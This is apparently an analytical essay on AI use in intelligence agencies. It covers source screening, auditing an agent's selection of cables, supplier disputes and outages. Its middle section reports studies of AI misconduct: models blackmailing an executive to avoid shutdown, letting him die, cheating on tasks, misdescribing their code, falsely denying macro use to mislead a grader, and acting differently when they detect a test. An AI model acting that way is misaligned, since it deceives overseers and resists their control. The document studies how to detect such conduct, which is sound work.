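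Security staff usually question a walk-in before a case officer does. Mohammad Aghaei, a former member of an Iranian paramilitary force, told Reuters that he went to the US consulate in Istanbul in 2011 and asked for the CIA. He said guards strip-searched him, and a diplomatic security official questioned him for several hours, repeatedly leaving the room and returning with new questions. He met a CIA officer only after that. Former officials said this was the standard procedure. The AI officer would take over part of this questioning.

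Suppose 1,000 people walk in and ten of them have real secrets to offer. If the screen classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly, it passes nine or ten of the real sources and about 50 of the other 990. Of the 59 people who pass, 16 per cent are real sources. The table compares this screen with a more accurate one, and with a cautious one that passes nearly every real source but rejects only 80 per cent of the others.

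| Screen | People who pass | Share of them who are real | Chance of rejecting at least one real source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate for both groups | 59 | 16% | 40% |
| 98% accurate for both groups | 30 | 33% | 18% |
| Passes 99% of real sources, rejects 80% of others | 208 | 5% | 10% |

Case officers would save a great deal of time with any of these. Fifty-nine meetings are far fewer than 1,000, and the officer in each would have much better odds. But "safely" is too strong a word when there is a 40 per cent chance of turning away somebody who matters. In 1992 the American embassy in Latvia turned away Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist. He went to the British, and MI6 brought him out of Russia with thousands of pages of notes on Soviet spies. Human screeners made that mistake, and nobody has published an error rate for them, so an AI screen might still be better than a human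 one.

The calculation treats mistakes as random, but a hostile service sends dangles to cause them deliberately. Suppose 30 of the 990 are dangles, rehearsed so well that half of them get through. The 95 per cent screen would then pass about 15 dangles and nine or ten real sources. If the case officer takes a pass as a sign of good faith, the screen has made her easier to deceive. Real volunteers, meanwhile, are often frightened and angry, and some sound deranged. The officer's service could use the software to rank volunteers and suggest questions, and have a person re-interview some of those ranked lowest, which would also show how often the software is wrong.

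### Meeting in person under surveillance

Because messages may be forged, Mulligan suggests using fewer of them and relying more on techniques such as dead drops and brush passes. In a dead drop, a source leaves something at an agreed place for the case officer to collect later. In a brush pass, one hands it to the other as they walk by. Both techniques convey information and show who sent it. The source may still be lying or mistaken, but a forger cannot interfere with the exchange from a computer abroad. Mulligan adds that AI might weaken encryption, either by finding flaws in the software or by tricking users into giving up their keys. Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* quotes him as saying that human intelligence will need "a real, essential human element" for the foreseeable future.

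An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes the same case but concedes that AI will "supercharge surveillance". Case officers used to walk or drive for hours to check that nobody was following them. SCSP writes that cameras now record the whole route, so a security service may not need to follow anyone. A source who collects a package a week after the officer left it will appear on the same camera, and software can compare the two visits years later. Mulligan expects that a system will be able to assess whether something changed hands as two people pass in the street, and identify the passer-by from his face.

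By a rough calculation, a security service might need only three dead drops to identify a source. If 5,000 people in a city of a million pass any given spot in a week, and cameras recognise them all, the service has 5,000 suspects after one drop. After two drops in different districts, about 25 people will have passed both spots by chance. After three, probably only the source will have passed every spot.

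That assumes the service knows which three of the officer's stops were drops. If she made 300 stops that year and any of them might have been a drop, about 190,000 residents would have passed at least three of the places by chance, and the source would be hidden among them. Mulligan similarly argues that a security service can investigate every paper cup that a suspected intelligence officer drops, though it cannot investigate every cup dropped by anyone. He concludes that officers must behave more naturally than before and that their cover matters more, which favours those who do not pose as diplomats.

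Personal contact also fails for ordinary human reasons. The CIA officer who met Aghaei in Istanbul told him to come back to the consulate once he had gathered some names. According to a former US official, the agency had known for a year from intercepted calls that Iranian operatives were watching the building. Aghaei went back to the consulate and was imprisoned soon after he returned home. A veteran officer told Reuters that evading surveillance can take hours, which some colleagues consider too much trouble for an untested volunteer. Software that checked proposed meeting places against known surveillance might have caught the problem without communicating with Aghaei.

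The energy ministry official can travel, so the safest arrangement for him is probably an occasional meeting in a third country, with few messages in between. At the meeting, his case officer can see whether he looks ill or frightened, agree new ways to recognise each other, and repeat any promise the service means to keep. A source who cannot leave a heavily watched city has a harder choice, because messages may be forged and meetings filmed. AI can help his case officer compare those dangers, but she knows things about him that are not in any file, and he has agreed to trust her.

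## Can agencies tell what a model is doing with its access?

An agency that wants to know how an AI agent used its access while drafting the gas assessment can examine four records.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judgement and the reports cited for it | Reports that the agent read and left out |
| Action log | Searches, opened files and tool results | Why the agent used one file and dropped another |
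| Written reasoning | Steps that the model wrote out before answering | Influences that never appeared in the text |
| Internal activity | Patterns in the numbers inside the model as it works | Whatever the reading method skips or mistranslates |

### Right answers and missing evidence

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculator tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the tool's result, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

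Anyone grading that answer would find nothing wrong with it. Only the log of the tool's result shows that the model disregarded a piece of evidence. This did no harm, because the evidence was false. In the gas case, an agent might disregard the pipeline maintenance schedule and still forecast correctly, because the cabinet had decided to cut exports. The analyst would then trust the agent more next time, when it might disregard a file that should change the forecast.

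Comparing forecasts with events cannot reveal such omissions, because many selections of evidence lead to the same conclusion. An agent that uses seven of the 12 cables it reads can choose them in 792 ways, and a large share of those selections might support the same key judgement. A correct result can also hide the fact that an agent broke a rule. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an example from tests by the security company Irregular.

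Reviewers can miss a discrepancy even when they have the full record. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat. An automated grader flagged some runs, and peralice skimmed them and suspected bugs in the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the differences changed what the solutions did.

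Written reasoning does not reliably fill the gap, because it can leave out what matters most. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's internal activity into text, the translation described the line as a way to mislead whatever would grade the task. Nothing the model wrote mentioned this. OpenAI researchers had the opposite problem with a model whose written reasoning about tests and scoring was so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a safety test.

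### The blackmail experiment of 2025

Graves bases her argument on an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. Emails in the account showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential information or helped with corporate espionage.

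The researchers had removed most of the harmless alternatives. They wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer more options. In an earlier version with Claude Opus 4, they also encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its response. A harsher version let models cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die, and most of them did so under some conditions. Anthropic called this harsher setup "extremely contrived".

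The experiment shows that a model may turn ordinary office emails into a harmful plan that nobody asked for. How often a model would attempt blackmail in real use also depends on how often the experiment's conditions arise, so the 96 per cent rate is not a forecast. If one task in 100,000 combined a threat to the model with a usable secret, a model that attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of those cases would do so about once in 104,000 tasks. Nobody knows how often such conditions arise inside an intelligence agency.

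The experiment is also a poor guide to the job that Graves worries about most, which is selecting cables. A blackmail note is easy to recognise as misconduct, but an agent that selects cables makes hundreds of small choices a day, and an inspector could defend almost any one of them.

### What a score of zero means

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Graves cites a near-zero rate for a slightly earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and warns agencies not to be reassured by it. Anthropic's explanation of that rate strengthens her warning, because Sonnet 4.5 had trained on invented scenarios much like the test and still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

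In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations similar to those in three tests of misconduct. The model's average rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which an AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well and also improved the model's score on a broader assessment. The researchers warn that training on near copies of a test makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much.

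Anthropic used near copies only for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so its later models' scores of zero are better evidence, but Kutasov and colleagues do not consider them a guarantee. An agency comparing suppliers' scores should therefore ask how each supplier obtained its score.

Anthropic has since published a follow-up on less dramatic failures in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript. An intelligence agency has more reason to fear these failures than blackmail, because an official who receives a threat is likely to report it, while a mislabelled intercept can enter an assessment unnoticed.

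### Models that recognise tests

Test results are a weaker guide to how a model behaves in ordinary work if the model can tell it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, ran an Anthropic misconduct test on models from three Chinese companies. Within a few months, the Chinese models went from almost never showing awareness of the test to showing it nearly as often as American models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80 per cent on the same measure.

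Recognising a test matters most when it changes what a model does. peralice took a task that Fable 5.2 tended to cheat on and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. An agency that saw only the 7 per cent figure would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats without the sentence by a factor of almost five. The finding comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

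Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly infers it is in a safety test but wrongly concludes that the scoring rewards obedience, so it follows a dangerous instruction. Inspectors therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a few points to the measured rate of misbehavior.

The safety laboratory Apollo Research found a related pattern in GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. While reading transcripts of standard tests, Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced in training and become more likely in future. The researchers had not tried to provoke this, and the tasks did not mention training.

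In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it treated as the developer's. They worry that the same reasoning could help a model with bad goals behave well throughout training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during training. They want evaluators to examine models throughout training, but an agency that buys a finished model sees only the result. An agency that trains a model further on its own material could search the transcripts of that training for similar reasoning.

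### Turning internal activity into text

A language model represents each fragment of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to translate activations into ordinary language. They used three copies of the same model and left the first, which does the task, unchanged. They trained the second to describe the first copy's activations in words, and the third to rebuild each activation from its description alone. A description scores well if the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

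A description can score well and still be false, so the researchers also tested whether editing the description would change the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a note in its instructions offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the translation of its activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, turned the edited text back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity, which made odd answers much more common. The translation had apparently captured something that affected the answer, but the original behaviour was fragile and hard to reproduce on the public version of the model.

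The method found signs of test awareness that the models' written answers lacked. The researchers translated 50 random points from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any translation referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 real coding sessions (4 per cent) and took that as an approximate false-alarm rate. On ten of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model had never written anything about being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26 per cent for a standard coding benchmark and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with users.

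These percentages do not measure how strongly a model treats a task as a test. They also depend on the choice of 50 points per transcript. If the method wrongly flagged one translation in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. It can also miss awareness, as it did on the blackmail test, where it found less than the model had openly written down, apparently because the 50 points usually missed the relevant passage.

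A more serious weakness for intelligence work is that the translations often contain false details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the material. The researchers trust broad themes, and claims that recur at several points, more than particular facts. An inspector of the gas draft might therefore learn that the model treated technical explanations as unimportant, but could not rely on the translation to identify which cable it dropped for that reason.

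The method is also hard to apply to long transcripts. Each translation is about 500 tokens long, and the researchers consider it impractical to translate every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An agent that reads 200 cables of 500 tokens each takes in 100,000 tokens. Translating at every token would produce about 50 million tokens of explanation for a person or another model to read.

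Anthropic also tested the method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. AI auditors that could read the translations, but not the model's training data, uncovered the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent using other tools. This is an improvement, but the auditors still missed the motive in most attempts. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an agency that rents a closed model needs its supplier's help to use it.

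### A tilt in the morning brief

Graves gives the example of a clean, plausible morning brief. The gas case shows how an agent could skew which reports go into such a brief without writing a false sentence.

Overnight, 40 cables arrive about the gas dispute. Half point to political pressure and half to technical causes such as maintenance and faulty compressors, and the sources are equally good on both sides. The agent picks ten cables for the brief. On an average morning, it picks seven political cables and three technical ones, perhaps because its training text included many newspaper stories about gas as a weapon.

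A reviewer would find that every quotation matches its cable, every source descriptor is correct, and the probability words and caveats are intact. The brief also includes the alternative explanation, as Directive 203 requires. But suppose the analyst starts at even odds and each cable multiplies the odds of the explanation it supports by 1.2. A brief with five cables on each side would leave her at 50 per cent, while one with seven against three would take her to about 67 per cent, and the next morning's brief would push her further.

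One brief is not enough to show the tilt, because an agent that picked ten of the 40 cables at random would choose seven or more political ones on about one morning in seven. Over 20 mornings, though, random selection would yield about 100 political cables out of 200, while this agent would pick about 140. A total that high would occur by chance far less than once in a million months. To detect the tilt, someone has to keep a list of the discarded cables and sort them by the explanation they support, which an ordinary accuracy check does not involve.

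Even then, the imbalance might be justified, because the political cables could have been more important. Altered inputs can help an inspector tell whether that was the reason or the agent prefers political explanations. The inspector could write 60 pairs of cables that match in date, length, access and reliability, with one cable in each pair supporting a political explanation and the other a technical one. An agent with no preference should rank the political cable higher in about 30 pairs. If it did so in 42, the inspector would have good grounds for suspicion, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about three times in 1,000.

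Small changes to the input can greatly change a model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under other names than as "Claude". An inspector could change other details that should not matter, such as the order of the cables or the nationality of a source.

The agent might recognise invented cables as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, and models' measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. An agency has better material for realistic tests than any AI company does. It can replay last month's real cables with one detail changed, or run a duplicate agent on this morning's cables and never use the brief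 it produces.

Giving the same 40 cables to a second model is simpler. If the two lists share seven cables, the analyst has only six others to read, three from each list, and can judge whether the first agent should have included the three it left out. A matching list would not prove that the first agent chose well, because models share many errors.

She can also read a few rejected cables herself. If two of the 30 cables discarded each morning belonged in the brief, reading five at random would give her a 31 per cent chance of finding at least one that day and about an 84 per cent chance over five mornings. This takes perhaps half an hour a day and works even if the agent can recognise a test, because she is checking real work after it is finished. She may still undervalue a dull maintenance notice, as the agent did.

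### Who should do the checking

Graves would give this kind of work to a new type of counterintelligence officer, with a security clearance and enough technical knowledge to understand a model audit. The officer would work for the agency, not the supplier. The officer would start each day by reviewing which data each AI agent had used and which papers it had helped shape, then look for agents that behaved differently in high-stakes work or whose answers did not match their internal activity. Graves expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations.

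Comparing routine and high-stakes work could be valuable, but the results are hard to interpret because urgent cables also differ from routine ones in content. An officer could reuse the matched pairs, labeling the same pair routine in one run and urgent in the next. Any consistent change in ranking would then come from the label.

Graves also wants agencies to vet models repeatedly, as they do people with security clearances. She would recheck a model against new threats, changes in how the supplier trains it, newly discovered failures and the mission it serves. Changes in these are better triggers than a fixed date, because a model can stay the same for a year and then change overnight with an update. An agency could keep a private test set of old mornings and matched pairs and run it on every new version before analysts use it. It would have to replace the set regularly, in case the material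 ended up in training data.

Sceptics can reply that this is just ordinary testing, since a statistician could find the tilt in the morning brief without thinking about spies. Because inspectors can copy a model, they can also measure its reliability in a way that interviews and polygraphs don't allow for a person. If an agency runs 3,000 independent tests without a failure, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate on such tests is below 0.1 per cent.

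The reply is persuasive for faults that appear as often in tests as in real work, provided that testers measure selection as well as accuracy. It is weaker if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because the 3,000 clean results then show only how it behaves when tested. A model with a planted trigger would also pass every test that did not contain the trigger. Counterintelligence officers are used to subjects who behave well under inspection, and they would ask which report an adversary most wanted the agent to leave out. A testing team could learn to think this way by adding one or two such officers, so an agency probably does not need a separate profession.

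### Reopening old judgements

When an agency finds such a fault, Graves wants it to carry out a damage assessment. This would cover what the affected papers said, which decisions relied on them, and what the agency had told allied services.

If the agency discovers the tilt in June and the agent has been in use since January, there may be 100 briefs to check, with 1,000 chosen cables and 3,000 discarded ones. Inspectors could have a corrected agent redo each morning's selection and compare the lists. If the corrected agent replaced two cables in each brief, inspectors would have 200 omitted cables to read. At five minutes each, that would take about 17 hours, far less than investigators need to reconstruct what a human spy revealed over several years.

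Tracing the consequences would take longer. Analysts may have used a brief in a paper, colleagues may have cited the paper, and a policymaker may have repeated its judgement to an ally. The agency can trace this only if it recorded which briefs went into which papers. The agency also needs the original cables, the instructions and the old version of the model to establish what the faulty agent did.

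After five months of reading the briefs, the analyst has a settled view of how the energy ministry behaves, and she may treat the 200 omitted cables as minor exceptions to it. The agency would do better to give the reopened judgement to a colleague who never saw the briefs.

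## What happens when the supplier, the network or the skills are missing?

To reopen the gas judgement, an agency needs the old version of its model, a network to run it on, and a colleague who can weigh 200 cables without a draft to start from. It could lose any of these. A supplier can forbid a use of its model or retire a version, and a government can forbid its own staff to use the supplier. The network can fail, and people who have stopped doing a job by hand may no longer be able to do it. A second supplier helps when a model becomes unavailable, but not when the network fails or the skills are lost.

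### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, its terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the parallel case in Washington.

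| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept, and threatens either to label it a supply chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude without limits |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out |
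| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates the company a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, under different laws |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court declines to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

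The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) argued from three earlier cases in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Meanwhile, the exclusion upheld in September stands. The label keeps contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April.

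The Pentagon mainly argued that no private company should hold a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He later said the company had expected officials to call it "in real time" when they needed an exception to its limits. Commanders could not rely on a tool in their plans under those conditions.

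Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence to the California court that the company cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it.

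A California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. But the D.C. Circuit's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic now argues that this ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

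The analyst in the gas case would not have needed her tool for either forbidden purpose, but she could still have lost it when her own government ordered her to stop using it. The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so any replacement would be just as hard to inspect.

### What the cut-off did to users

The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products expired at the start of September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The change therefore took more than six months, even though rival suppliers were available and the defense secretary was pressing for it.

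Michael said that users of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system, preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude. He had a strong incentive to say so, and there seems to be no public comparison of the intelligence produced before and after the change. Another official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the gap is little evidence of how the models compare.

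Civilian departments moved faster and with less preparation. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

The NSA lost access to a model in a different way. In April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the agency began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. In June, the company suspended its top models after American officials ordered it to limit foreign access to them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

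### Several suppliers

Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April that "the whims of a single company" must not limit the agency's use of AI, and that the agency wanted to spread its work across several suppliers. He did not name Anthropic, according to Government Executive. Emil Michael has since called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often.

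Using several suppliers protects an agency well against a dispute with one of them. If each of three suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent. But a single event can also cut off all three, such as a government order, an outage at a cloud company that hosts them all, or a failure of the agency's own network. If the chance of such an event is 2 per cent a year, the chance of losing all three rises to about 2.1 per cent, and adding a fourth supplier would hardly reduce it.

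The agency also has to prepare alternatives before it needs them. Anthropic's top secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. A reserve model needs its own security approval, instructions and tests, and analysts have to use it often enough to know how it tends to behave. Each extra supplier also gives a hostile intelligence service another company to try to penetrate.

### When a new version changes the answer

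Michael warned in a memorandum that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. According to evidence in the California case, an installed model does not change, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before using it. Customers have less protection when they use a commercial service on the supplier's own servers, because the supplier can change the model overnight.

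Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) found a change of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first version of the paper, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 98 per cent in March 2023 to 2 per cent in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. Neither version of the model could really do the task. Before the update it mostly answered "prime" whatever the number, and afterwards it mostly answered "not prime".

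A similar change could affect the gas assessment. Suppose the old version drafts "the government will likely cut exports" and the new one, given the same cables, drafts "there is a roughly even chance". The policymaker will assume a source has reported something new. Directive 203 requires the analyst to explain whether her main judgement has changed, and she would have to say that it changed because the agency installed an update.

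To catch this in advance, an agency could run both versions on old cases, such as the private test set of past mornings described earlier. Outputs vary a little by chance, so it should first run the old version twice. Suppose the key judgement differs between those two runs in 10 of 200 cases, and between the old and new versions in 34. Chance would explain about 10 of the 34 differences, and the update probably caused the rest. Analysts could read all 34 and decide which version did better in each. If the new version did better in 24 and worse in 10, it looks like an improvement. But if those 10 all involve reports translated from the same language, the update may have made the system worse at handling that language.

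Old cases can make the newer model look better than it is, however. It was probably trained on more recent text, which may include news of whether the government cut exports last winter. Its forecasts would then seem better only because its training data included the outcome. The agency can avoid this by using cases whose outcome is still secret or came after the model's training data ends. It can also ignore the forecasts and check which cables each version selected and which caveats it kept.

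Test scores can miss a change that readers notice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said its automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. An agency would do well to let a few sceptical analysts work with a new version for some weeks while everyone else keeps the old one. It can do this only if the contract guarantees that the old version stays available.

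### Hosted and downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model. Others keep the weights closed and sell access, or install a copy in a secure cloud for a government.

| | Closed, on the supplier's servers | Closed, installed in a government cloud | Downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The supplier can change or withdraw it | The supplier may be unable to reach the copy, but can refuse to provide the next one | Nobody can withdraw a copy the agency already has |
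| Maintenance | The supplier does it | The supplier, the cloud company and the agency share it | The agency needs its own chips and engineers |
| Capability | The newest public models | Versions that have passed a security review | Usually behind the best closed models |
| Trust in origin | The agency can vet the company | The agency can vet the company and test the copy | The agency can examine the weights, but seldom all the training data |

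Downloadable models usually perform worse than the best closed ones. Public benchmarks can give a rough idea of the gap, but they are a poor guide to how well a model evaluates a source's report.

Much intelligence work may not suffer from using a somewhat older model. Before Ratcliffe's changes, slow security assessments already left CIA officers working with older technology than the public had. A model from last spring can still translate an intercept or summarise a maintenance schedule. The gap matters more when the task is to find software flaws before an adversary does.

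A model's country of origin is a harder problem. An agency that ran a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3 on an isolated network would not have to worry much about it sending secrets to China, but the model might still give slanted answers on subjects that matter to Beijing or contain planted triggers that ordinary tests miss. An American agency could reduce that worry by choosing a downloadable model from an American company, even if it was somewhat weaker. Most other countries have no leading developer of their own and must choose between foreign models, but with a downloadable one they at least don't need a foreign company's permission to keep running it.

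An agency could use a closed model for daily work and keep a downloadable one as a reserve. Having one would have let the Pentagon hurry less in 2026. The reserve is useful only if the agency has engineers who can run it, and those engineers will be hard to retain if the model is never used.

### Three days without the NSA's network

On Tuesday 17 November 2026, the NSA's classified internal network, NSANet, began to fail during what the agency called routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the trouble to patches for PHP, a common programming language, and told Congress it was not an attack. The agency said its "mission-critical capabilities" were fully operational, according to ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026).

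At NSA headquarters, the classified internal network worked only intermittently. Logging in put the heaviest load on it, so managers staggered arrivals, and by Tuesday evening they had closed the campus to most employees, according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. The disruption lasted three days. By Friday the agency was back to "normal conditions, with exceptions", according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*. Two people familiar with the situation told Matishak that intelligence operations at the NSA's Georgia site, which focuses on the Middle East, had not suffered.

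The NSA had planned for a failure of its internal network. *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency's backup centres around the country were expected to keep collecting signals intelligence. The difficulty can lie in processing what is collected. When the computers at NSA headquarters went down for about three days in January 2000, the agency kept collecting, but headquarters could not process what came in.

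Processing is also the work that intelligence services most want to give to AI. An AI tool usually sits behind the same login as everything else, so a second supplier doesn't help when nobody can log in. How much people can do by hand depends mostly on volume. The gas analyst receives 40 cables a night. At five minutes each, she could read them all in a little over three hours if somebody could get them to her on paper.

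A desk that sorts intercepts has no such option. Suppose it receives 5,000 a day, of which 50 matter. Software picks out 200, including 45 of the 50, and ten linguists read them. Without the software, the linguists can still read 200 a day, but if they choose at random they will find about two that matter. If they have a list of the most valuable telephone lines, and those lines account for 500 of the intercepts and 25 of those that matter, they will find about ten. Somebody has to write the list beforehand, keep it up to date and store it where people can reach it during an outage.

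The backlog also takes time to clear. After three days the desk has 15,000 unsorted intercepts. If its software can handle 6,000 intercepts a day and 5,000 new ones arrive each day, the desk needs another 15 days to catch up. A warning about the gas cut could sit in the pile for two weeks after the network recovered.

A small desk could cover part of the gap with a downloadable model on a separate machine that holds copies of the desk's recent files. Those copies would also need protection, and they should not include material from compartments the desk cannot normally open.

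### Whether people can still do the work

A fallback to manual work assumes that people remember how to do it. The best-known evidence of skill loss after AI use comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It includes only examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced the software, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

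These patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed. The clinics also did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 in all, and tired doctors may have missed more. The result suggests that skill can fade within months, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

A study of pilots gives a better idea of which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, gradually taking away the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The analyst's equivalent is keeping a picture of the energy ministry in her head and noticing when a report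 does not fit it.

We can't tell from either study how much skill an analyst would lose. The doctors still did the examination themselves while software flagged possible growths. A tool that writes the first draft takes over more of the job, which could make the loss larger. But much of an analyst's skill is knowledge of a country and its language, which may fade more slowly than a doctor's ability to spot growths. Analysts are less likely than doctors to notice a decline. A clinic can count the growths its doctors find each month, while a forecast about a cabinet may take a year to prove wrong, and poor analysis is only one possible reason.

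An agency could measure how analysts' skills change by having them work through an old case without AI once or twice a year and comparing their scores over time. The exercise would also give them practice. It takes analysts away from current work, so managers will be tempted to cancel it in busy years.

### Training analysts who never did it by hand

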